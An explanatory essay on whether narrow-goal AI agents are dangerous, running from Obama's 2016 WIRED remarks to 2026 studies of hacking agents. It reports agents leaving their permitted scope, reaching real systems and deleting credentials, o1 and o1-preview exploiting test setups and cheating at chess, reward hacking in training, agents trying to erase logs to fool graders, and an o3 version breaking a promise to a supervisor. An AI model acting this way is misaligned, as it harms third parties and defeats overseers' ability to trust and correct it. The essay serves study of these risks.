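# Could an AI given a narrow goal, such as breaking into one system, be dangerous?

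## The question Barack Obama raised in 2016, and the terms needed to discuss it

In 2016 Barack Obama, in his last months as president, agreed to edit an issue of the technology magazine WIRED. He chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss artificial intelligence with him. They met at the White House, with WIRED's editor-in-chief, Scott Dadich, as moderator. According to MIT News, the magazine published the conversation online on 12 October. Much of it was about self-driving cars, research funding and the lack of diversity in the technology industry, but Obama also raised the question of whether an AI with a single job, such as breaking into one system, could be a threat.

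Dadich had asked about a worry he associated with Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom then directed, reproduced Obama's answer. Obama wanted to start with "the more immediate concern", which he thought was solvable and involved "specialized AI", meaning systems that do one kind of task. His first example was an algorithm that maximises profits on the New York Stock Exchange. He reasoned that if a computer could play the board game Go, such an algorithm was probably not far off, and whoever developed it first could bring down the market or at least damage trust in it. His second example was an algorithm with the instruction "Go penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles." If that was its only job, and it was self-teaching and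 "just a really effective algorithm", Obama said, "then you've got problems."

Obama then said his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". They should worry about hostile actors, with or without a state behind them, who could penetrate systems. He saw this as much the same cybersecurity work the government was already doing, but harder, because the people deploying such algorithms would be "a lot better now". Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016), a short report on the video of the conversation, includes the remark that the vulnerability of many systems was "gonna be coming around pretty quick".

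Ito mostly agreed, with one caveat about generalised AI, a system that could do the whole range of things people can do. He said a few people saw a fairly high chance of it within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs first. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*, highlighted another part of the interview, where Obama compared computer security to public health. A country can build walls against tanks but not against a flu. Obama thought a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) was more like the flu, so early detection and a quick response would do more good than armour. He expected the same approach to help with AI threats. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted a White House report from the same month,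 *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Obama's advisers put general AI at least decades away and expected narrow AI to play a growing part in both cyber attack and defence, which was consistent with his example.

### Three conditions, two claims

Obama attached three conditions to the missile algorithm. "Only job" describes the system's purpose. A system has a narrow goal when someone has told it to bring about a single, specified result, such as retrieving one file from one machine. "Self-teaching" means that the system gets better at the job through its own practice, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote. "Really effective" describes how good it gets. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. A thermostat has one job but doesn't learn. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997,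 had one job and was superb at it, but it relied largely on rules that engineers had supplied.

A narrow goal is also different from a narrow AI. Obama was talking about specialised systems, which can do only one sort of thing. But a person can also give a narrow goal to a general model, one that writes code, reads documents and makes plans, and the AI systems that do the most capable hacking in 2026 are general models. Much of the comfort in the word "specialised" came from the idea that the system could do nothing else, which isn't true of a general model, even when its goal is narrow.

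The first claim is that an algorithm with a single job could itself be dangerous. The second is that hostile people breaking into systems are the nearer danger. Both could be true. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still holds a view close to the second. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, without changing their goals much.

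Obama's example doesn't fit the first claim well, though. Someone must have told the algorithm to launch missiles, and that person is a hostile actor. Harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system is misuse, so on a plain reading the missile algorithm is a case of misuse. Its goal is narrow, but it is also harmful in itself. A fair test of the first claim needs a case where the person who sets the goal means no harm and the system does harm while pursuing it.

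### What machines could do in 2016

No system in 2016 met all three of Obama's conditions for the job of hacking. Two famous ones each met some of them.

The first was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, by four games to one. Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, had explained the training a few weeks earlier in *AlphaGo*. The program contained neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable connections. One network chose the next move and another predicted the winner. DeepMind first trained them on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until they could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind wanted the program to play better than the people it was imitating, so the networks then played thousands of games against each other,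 and the training process adjusted their connections by trial and error.

This second stage is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. In Go, the score is a win or a loss for the whole game, with no marks for individual moves. The program repeatedly plays a game to the end, and the moves that led to a win become slightly more likely next time. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind's paper on the system, reports that the trained networks, without looking ahead at all, could match the best older programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

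A system that learns in this way can do things its teachers never did. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that, by DeepMind's own data, a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing. Google concluded in its account of the match that AlphaGo could find solutions that people either "have been trained not to play or would not consider". Lee found an equally improbable move in the fourth game, which he won. Such surprises are delightful in Go, where AlphaGo can act only on the board and the rules settle in advance what it can do there.

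The second system was a hacking machine. On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. It was the first hacking tournament in which every competitor was a machine, and it used a version of capture the flag. In the simplest capture-the-flag test, the organisers hide a piece of data, the flag, behind some defence, and the competitor succeeds by retrieving it. DARPA's version also required the competitors to defend. Seven machines, the finalists from a field of more than 100 teams, received programs that nobody had analysed before. Without human help, they had to find the flaws, prove them by attacking their opponents, and repair their own copies. Their builders watched from a lounge beside the stage, according to Communications of the ACM. The machines even found some flaws that DARPA's designers had not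 planted deliberately.

DARPA (2016) gave the $2 million first prize to Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. The day after the final, Mayhem began a second tournament against the best human teams at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and came last of 15. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had said beforehand that any other result would be shocking. David Brumley (2018) reported in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem scored 72,047, close behind the next team's 73,368, and was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. The winners scored 113,555.

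Brumley, who led the company that built Mayhem, said it was precise and tireless, and could work through complicated program states in a fraction of a second where a good human team had got stuck. But it searched only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had told it to search for, while people invent new kinds of attack. Mayhem did the kind of work in Obama's example, but it did not teach itself how, as AlphaGo had with the board game Go. Obama was imagining a system that did both, and nobody had built one by October 2016.

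### What a break-in consists of

A break-in is usually a long series of fairly dull steps. The intruder first needs a way in, and two kinds are common. One is a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. Software makers repair flaws when they learn of them, which can take a while. Analysts cited by DARPA put the average at ten months, and one flaw that became known in 2014 had been in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The other way in is to use credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw, because the system treats the intruder as the password's owner.

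Either of these gives the intruder a foothold, meaning control of one account or one machine. The foothold is often unimportant, such as a salesperson's laptop, and seldom holds what the intruder came for. The intruder therefore looks for other machines that the first one can reach, credentials left on them, and accounts with more authority. Each discovery widens the intruder's access. The harmful act, such as copying data, altering it or shutting something down, tends to come near the end.

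The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Real attacks can take human experts days or weeks. AISI also pointed out that even the hardest capture-the-flag tests check particular skills in isolation, so a high score is weaker evidence than it looks that a system could carry out a whole attack.

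A system's route is the series of actions it takes to reach its goal. Even when the goal is one file on one machine, the route may run through a dozen other machines.

### Agents, sandboxes and scope

Mayhem carried out a search that its builders had designed in detail. The AI systems that now attempt break-ins are agents, which use tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Each is built around a language model like those behind chatbots. Developers train the model on a great deal of text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Other software connects the model to tools such as a command line, where it can type instructions to a computer.

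A person gives the model a goal. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. This cycle may repeat thousands of times, and the person who set the goal may not have chosen, or even seen, any of the commands.

Agents are now far better at this than Mayhem was. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. The newer model's median cost was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error had made the start easier than it intended.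 Even so, the "really effective" ability to break in that Obama described is no longer hypothetical.

To keep an agent on a hacking test from attacking anything that matters, testers put it and its targets in a sandbox, a computing environment that they intend to keep cut off from other systems. In 2016, DARPA physically isolated its seven machines. They ran on stage inside an air gap, with no network connection to the outside, and the only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. According to Communications of the ACM, the purpose was to prevent tampering, so the organisers were worried about outsiders interfering with the machines, whereas the worry with agents is that they will reach systems outside the sandbox. Many sandboxes now also rely on software settings to isolate machines that do have some outside connection, and people sometimes get those settings wrong.

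Every task also has a scope, the set of systems and actions it permits, even if nobody has written it down. Companies that pay human testers to attack them normally spell out the scope in a contract. An agent may receive only the goal, on the assumption that the sandbox will keep it within scope. That assumption failed several times in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

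## What a narrow goal limits and what it leaves open

The word "narrow" can describe four things that are easy to confuse. A narrow goal is a single, specified result. A narrow ability is skill at only one kind of task. A narrow permission allows a system to act only within a small scope. A bounded goal can be completed, and nothing the system does after that counts as doing better.

Suppose a customer hires a locksmith to open her front door. The goal is narrow, and it is also bounded, because the job ends when the door opens. The permission is narrow too, since it covers only her door. But the locksmith can open most of the doors on the street. The neighbours are safe because the locksmith respects the permission, not because the goal is narrow.

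A chess program is safe for other reasons. It has only one skill and, like AlphaGo, can act only on a board. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), described game-playing machines that gave each possible play a weight and chose the one with the greatest weight among those the rules allowed, so they couldn't cheat, however well they played.

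A hacking agent told to retrieve one flag has a goal as narrow and bounded as the locksmith's, but it lacks both of the chess program's protections. Its ability is broad because it runs on a general model, and its permissions are only as narrow as its instructions and sandbox make them.

A narrow goal can also be unbounded, with no point at which it is complete. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose machinery aims only at maximum productivity. The owner may be bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

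A narrow goal does not give an AI narrow permissions, though in practice the two are easily confused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required. In one the agent telephoned an airport without being asked, and in another it read the user's bank activity to help budget a trip. Reading the bank records probably did help with the budget, but it was still outside the scope of the day's goals.

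### What the goal leaves out

A goal ranks outcomes for the system pursuing it. If the goal is to obtain a file, every outcome with the file ranks above every outcome without it. Two outcomes with the file rank equally, even if the system broke into a hospital's network to reach one of them. Anything the goal omits doesn't affect the ranking. Narrowing the goal doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because a shorter description omits more.

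Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). He said that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. This happens because the system can raise its score by giving up a little of something outside its objective to get a little more of something in it. If each further trade also raises the score, the system has no reason to stop until there is nothing left to give up.

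In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world but a robot's goal mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute can require lowering others. They showed that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute its goal omits ends up at its minimum.

One of their examples has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the person's satisfaction is the sum of the four. Say the world starts with 5 of each, for a total of 20, the highest possible. A robot that counts only two of the attributes will raise those to about 7.1 each and, if attributes can't go below zero, reduce the other two to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

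The theorem assumes, though, that the attributes compete and that the robot keeps optimising until it can do no better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that losing the unmentioned attributes may not make things worse overall. It is certain to do so only if those attributes can fall far enough and no gain elsewhere can make up for the loss. So on this argument, we should expect the agent to be indifferent rather than malicious. An agent looking for one file has no reason to interfere with a hospital that is no use to it. The danger arises when something the goal omits is in the way or would help, which is common in hacking because the route to one machine often runs through others.

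It is less clear whether the argument covers bounded goals. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says Russell's claim is probably true of a system that maximises something, but might not hold if the variables only need to reach plausible values. A bounded goal removes the bottle factory's problem, since an agent gains nothing by retrieving the same file twice, but it doesn't limit how the agent retrieves the file the first time.

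### Genies, Midas and the monkey's paw

Russell compared the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Wiener had used similar stories in 1960, though not Midas, and said that the magic in them is literal-minded.

The wishes go wrong in different ways. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and "everything" includes his food and his daughter. The apprentice makes a broom carry water, a reasonable thing to want, but the task has no end and he doesn't know the charm that stops it. The closest match to a narrow goal is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells. A man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and the company is sending £200 in consolation. The wish was for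 one specified result and was complete once the money arrived, but the way it was fulfilled caused all the harm.

Wiener also wrote that if a machine acts too fast for its owner to intervene, the owner had better be sure that its purpose is the one he really desires and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In an example close to the one Barack Obama chose 56 years later, Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

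Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, thinks there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a simulated Go board. He would rather build machines that are uncertain what people want, since that uncertainty gives them a reason to defer to people. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) argues that nobody can outsmart a wish-granting genie by wording a request carefully, because people never list all the exceptions to what they ask for. Someone who asks a friend for coffee, for example, doesn't have to rule out buying a plantation or grabbing a cup from the nearest stranger.

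Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, applied the genie comparison to working agents. They proposed measuring the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the AI did. They distinguished a genie that misreads the request from one that understands it but disregards the damage it does in carrying it out. Only the second kind matters much for a goal like retrieving one file, since there is little to misread.

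*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes a man named Andrew who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. His AI agent removed the person who was first, then reported that Andrew had moved up to third. The fact that the booking system let the agent do this doesn't mean the task permitted it.

Later that month, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier used the phrase "genie behavior" for agents that had acted against real people and organisations during a British government security test. He thought the agents had found loopholes in the test's instructions and hadn't broken any rules. He may be right about the wording, but a human tester with the same instructions would hardly have read them as permission to do this. Schneier's coffee example makes the same point.

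### A worked example

An agent can have a strong incentive to take a forbidden route if its score depends only on success. Suppose an agent on a hacking test has a 5 percent chance of finding the flag if it stays within its permitted scope and a 60 percent chance if it goes outside. If success scores 1 and failure 0, regardless of scope, the forbidden route scores 0.60 on average, twelve times the permitted route's 0.05.

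Now suppose the testers catch 20 percent of breaches and subtract a penalty P for each one they catch. The forbidden route is then worth 0.60 − 0.20P, and the permitted route wins only if

0.60 − 0.20P < 0.05, which means P > 2.75.

So the penalty for getting caught has to be nearly three times the value of success. In general, if success is worth 1, the penalty must exceed the difference between the chances of success with and without a breach, divided by the chance of getting caught. If the testers catch only 1 percent of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 55 times the value of success. If they catch 20 percent and also cancel the success whenever they catch a breach, 2.15 times is enough.

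An agent has the most to gain from leaving its scope when the permitted route can't succeed, and testers sometimes set an impossible task by accident. If giving up scores 0, an unpenalised route outside the scope has a higher expected score even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Testers could give credit for an honest report that the task can't be done within its scope. In this example, the credit would have to be worth more than 0.60 to beat an unpenalised breach, and an agent seeking that credit would also give up on tasks it had a 5 percent chance of solving. Schneier and Raghavan saw a similar problem with their genie coefficient, on which a model could get a perfect score by stalling or refusing.

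The goal in this example is narrow and bounded, but neither property changes the result. The scope changes it only if the agent has a reason not to exceed it, which could be a penalty from the testers or a reluctance the agent already has.

### Whether a sensible system would infer the limits

A human contractor asked to get into a locked shed won't go through the neighbour's wall, even if nobody told him not to. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a machine that grants wishes, explains why people overlook how much they rely on this reluctance. If someone asks for help getting their mother out of a burning building, it doesn't occur to anyone to blow up the building. People rule out the terrible options before they compare the others, so the request sounds safer than it is.

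This is a serious objection to the omitted-variable argument. The argument is about the goal a system actually pursues, which may contain much more than the words of the request. If an AI fills in the unstated limits as a contractor does, its goal includes them even though the request doesn't.

Schneier argued in 2021 that an AI doesn't understand the abstract concept of cheating. A person who designs engine software to cheat on an emissions test knows that it is cheating, he wrote, but an AI that found the same trick would not. This no longer describes language models well, since they have been trained on a lot of text about cheating and can usually explain what is wrong with it. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) still maintain in *AIs as Modern Genies* that AI hasn't learned to grasp the unstated context of a request.

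Some evidence supports them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements, such as privacy limits, that the models could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios. These results date from February, and AI models change quickly.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, isolated the effect of stating the scope. They gave coding agents harmless jobs that could be finished within scope, in two versions that were identical except for a paragraph saying what the user had authorised. The agent Claude Code went out of scope in 17.1 percent of the paired scenarios without the paragraph and in none with it. In one job, tidying a folder, three of the four agents tested deleted the only copy of a set of credentials. The software around the model also made a large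 difference. Three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model, while a fourth, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

So agents do infer limits, though less reliably than a good contractor, and Claude Code kept to the limits when it had them in writing. But all those jobs could be finished within the limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has 30 hacking tasks in which the agent can reach the flag only by breaking the scope. Eight models attempted each task with no scope, to measure their ability, and again with the scope stated in plain language. The models broke the stated scope in 13 to 66 percent of runs. Stating the rules formally worked no better overall than stating them casually.

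These rates are probably somewhat high. An AI judge identified many of the violations, and a human expert who checked a sample found that it had missed none but had marked some innocent runs as violations. Retrieving a flag under a stated scope proves a violation, and counting only the runs where the agent submitted one gives 4 to 32 percent. Caldwell and colleagues also regard their rates as an upper limit for work in which a permitted route exists. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because they used different tasks and mostly different models, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which the incentive to leave the scope is strongest when the permitted route yields nothing.

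The failures don't seem to come from simple ignorance of the limits, and some experiments test this directly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a judgment-action gap as the difference between what a model judges to be right as an observer and what it does as the agent in the same situation. *SEAM* (2026) measured something similar in agents that operate websites by reading the screen. The agents carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harmful actions available to them. In 81 to 89 percent of those cases, the same agent had said, when asked separately, that it should stop.

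Part of that gap may be closer to forgetting than to disregard. The agents recognised that they should stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the fact that made an action harmful was on the record in front of them, but in only 2 to 14 percent when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. A long break-in takes far more steps, and an agent may have read the scope of its task only at the start.

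Justin Cappos, a computer security professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, said that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless their developers explicitly train them not to. Developers do train them not to, with uneven results, but a more capable model isn't necessarily less restrained. In ScopeBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81 percent of the unrestricted tasks, and its Sonnet 4.6 solved 71 percent. Opus also stayed within the stated scope more often, in 70 percent of runs compared with 34 percent for Sonnet. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, expects models to get better at avoiding genie-like behaviour, as they did at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers.

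An agent can also show restraint too late. In 46 of the ScopeBench runs, an agent went out of scope and found the flag, but then didn't hand it in. On a client's live network, the break-in would already have happened. Caldwell and colleagues repeatedly saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope and spend their remaining turns looking for a permitted way to get the same result.

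## How a self-teaching system finds routes nobody planned

The agents in ScopeBench worked out for themselves how to get outside their scope, which is much of what Barack Obama seems to have meant by "self-teaching". But the term covers four different processes, and stopping one doesn't stop the others.

The simplest way for a system to teach itself is to search within a single attempt. An agent tries a command, reads the output and tries something else. This doesn't change the model, so its next attempt starts from scratch. Learning from reward happens earlier, during training. Developers score the model's attempts and adjust its connections, which changes how it behaves in every later task. Agents can also pass notes or tools between attempts, for example by leaving a file where another agent will find it. The model stays the same, but the later agent starts with what the earlier one discovered.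 A system can also rewrite its own code or help train the model that will replace it.

Obama mentioned the game of Go in the same answer, so he was probably thinking of learning from reward, as AlphaGo did. DeepMind could stop that kind of learning by ending the training. But an agent can still search and read notes months after its training ends.

### Why training repeats an unintended success

To train a language model with reinforcement learning, developers typically choose a task and write a grader, a program that scores each attempt at it. The model attempts the task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's connections to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This process repeats over thousands of tasks.

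The grader often checks only the result, so an attempt that succeeds by a route the developers didn't intend gets the same score as an honest success, and training reinforces it equally. Earning the score by such a route is called reward hacking. Training also reinforces the whole attempt, not just the decisive step. If the agent spent an hour looking around the machine before it found a way past the task, looking around becomes more likely too.

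The effect can build quickly. Take the agent from the earlier worked example, which has a 5 percent chance of success within its scope and a 60 percent chance outside it. Suppose that before training it leaves its scope only once in 100 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it will have about 495 permitted successes and 60 forbidden ones, so the forbidden route makes up 1 percent of the attempts but 11 percent of the successes. If each round of training makes the model copy the mix of routes found in its own successes, it will take the forbidden route 11 percent of the time in the second round, 59 percent in the third and 95 percent in the fourth. In each round, the odds of taking the forbidden route are multiplied by the ratio of the two success rates:

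new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.05) = old odds × 12

Real training takes smaller steps over more rounds, but it moves in the same direction. The direction reverses if the permitted route works better than the forbidden one. If the permitted route succeeded 90 percent of the time, the odds of the model taking the forbidden route would fall by a third each round, and the model would eventually stop using it. If the permitted route never works, every success comes from the forbidden route, and one lucky success can shape everything the model learns from that task.

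The formula also implies that training can't directly reward a route the model never tries, since twelve times zero is zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments on this with games in which using a key usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the switch appeared in one in 23 of the decisions the models had first learned from, they learned to make it in nine out of ten training runs that used small groups of attempts, and training closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was too rare, training strengthened the old habit of using the key and left the models playing worse than they would have without it.

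Developers may not be able to keep a bad habit out by making sure it almost never succeeds, because habits can spread from one situation to another. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something more general from the other rules.

A shortcut found early in training can stop an agent from ever finding a harder solution that would earn more reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) recounts an experiment with small learning agents whose reward imitated bodily needs, such as hunger. The researchers gave the agents an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use it and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more. The researchers then had a computer search for a better reward, but that one also failed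 once they added an easy reset.

### Boats, evolved creatures and hide-and-seek

Two months after Obama's interview, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published what became the standard example of reward hacking. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

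Similar things had been happening for decades in digital evolution, where a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies those again. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' stories of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* in 2018. In one case, researchers wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of walking, and scored them by their speed over a short period. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that reached high speeds by falling over. In another, researchers were evolving repairs to faulty software, and scored each variant by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and every variant then got a perfect score because there was nothing left to compare the output with.

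The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. Before long, he had organisms that didn't copy themselves under the test's particular conditions but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. A process that generates variety and keeps whatever scores well was enough to produce this behavior, without any intent to deceive.

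OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is a gentler case. Two teams of simulated agents played in a world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when the seekers couldn't see them, the seekers scored when they could, and neither team scored for using objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Then the seekers found they could stand on a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. OpenAI had not known its simulated world allowed this.

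In all these cases, the system could act only inside a game or simulation and needed a great many trials. The researchers had plenty of time to notice what was happening, and the worst outcome was a wasted experiment.

### The o1 hacking test and the chess study

In September 2024, OpenAI described something similar in its safety assessment of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In one test, a capture-the-flag exercise, o1 had to break into a target machine. A fault had stopped the target from starting, so the task was impossible as designed. While looking for the target, the model found that a mistake in the test setup gave it more control over the test's machines than OpenAI had intended. It used that control to get the flag without carrying out the attack the test required.

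OpenAI called this behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. That seems fair, since a human technician who found the target switched off might well have tried to start it, and nothing outside the test was affected. But o1 found an unplanned route in one attempt, while the hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games. It hadn't practised this trick, but the general skill of searching that it had learned in training was enough. So nobody could have watched the habit develop over many attempts and corrected it in time.

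Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this kind of search in early 2025. It told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games, for instance by changing the stored position of the pieces, and won 6 percent of all its games that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried to cheat in 11 percent. Slightly older models, including GPT-4o, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

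Few people would say the models did as they were told, even though the instruction was to win and didn't mention the rules of chess. o1-preview and R1 had both had extensive reinforcement learning in reasoning and GPT-4o hadn't, which suggests that this training may have contributed to the behavior. The evidence is weak, because the models differed in many other ways too.

### What OpenAI found in its own training

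Better evidence comes from records of training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI then searched millions of records from past training and testing, including the models' chains of thought, to find out where the behaviour came from. Its technical report, published in August, gives two examples from training.

In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library, which is code that other programs use, without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. It found a weakness in the setup that let it access the hidden copy, and it put the original code into its answer. The outputs matched, so the agent got its reward.

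In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time showing a particular moment in April 2025. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings widely, gained full control of the machine it was working on, and changed the time from there, which also earned it the reward.

The second task closely matches the arithmetic above. The permitted route couldn't succeed, so training could only reinforce successes reached by forbidden routes. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks. It tries to repair faulty ones, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make this difficult at the scale on which it trains. Anthropic has had faulty tasks too. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports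 that during this freeze the company flagged more than 10 percent of the training environments in use, for faults that ranged from openings for reward hacking to tasks that didn't work.

OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led up to the incident, although most of it was fairly mundane, such as finding answers on public websites. During one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems, outside the bounds of the task. They did this most when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

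The theory predicts this rise, but one run doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. The model was also becoming more capable during the run, and a more capable model can probe in ways an earlier version couldn't. Still, OpenAI confirmed that unintended successes had earned rewards, and it believes those rewards can reinforce the behaviour.

Some agents also tried to erase or alter their own records so that the automated grader wouldn't detect that they had got the flag by cheating. These attempts didn't change the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read, and the models described their plans openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

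### Learning a trick or learning to please the grader

A model rewarded for a shortcut may learn a specific trick, such as skipping a difficult test whenever one appears, or it may learn to work out what the grader is checking and provide that. The second habit, called reward-seeking, matters more here because a model can apply it to tasks it has never seen.

A model that aims to do what the user wants is hard to tell apart from one that aims to satisfy the grader, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred a certain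 style of code and the company's leaders preferred the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming work. The more the copies' style followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

The researchers didn't state the preference in the instructions, because a capable model may suspect a test and adjust its answers. To check the method, they also deliberately trained models to please the user, the grader or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

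They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between the other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less, so the models hadn't just become more obedient in general.

In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Before it had read any of the documents, the late version broke the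 promise close to 87 percent of the time.

A narrow goal may not constrain a reward-seeking model. Someone who tells the model to retrieve one file and stay within a stated scope assumes it will follow both instructions. The model may instead use them to infer what earns a high score. It will then stay within the scope if it predicts that someone will grade that, but perhaps not otherwise.

This result may not hold for released models, which get safety training that the o3 versions didn't. It may also depend on how a company trains its models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

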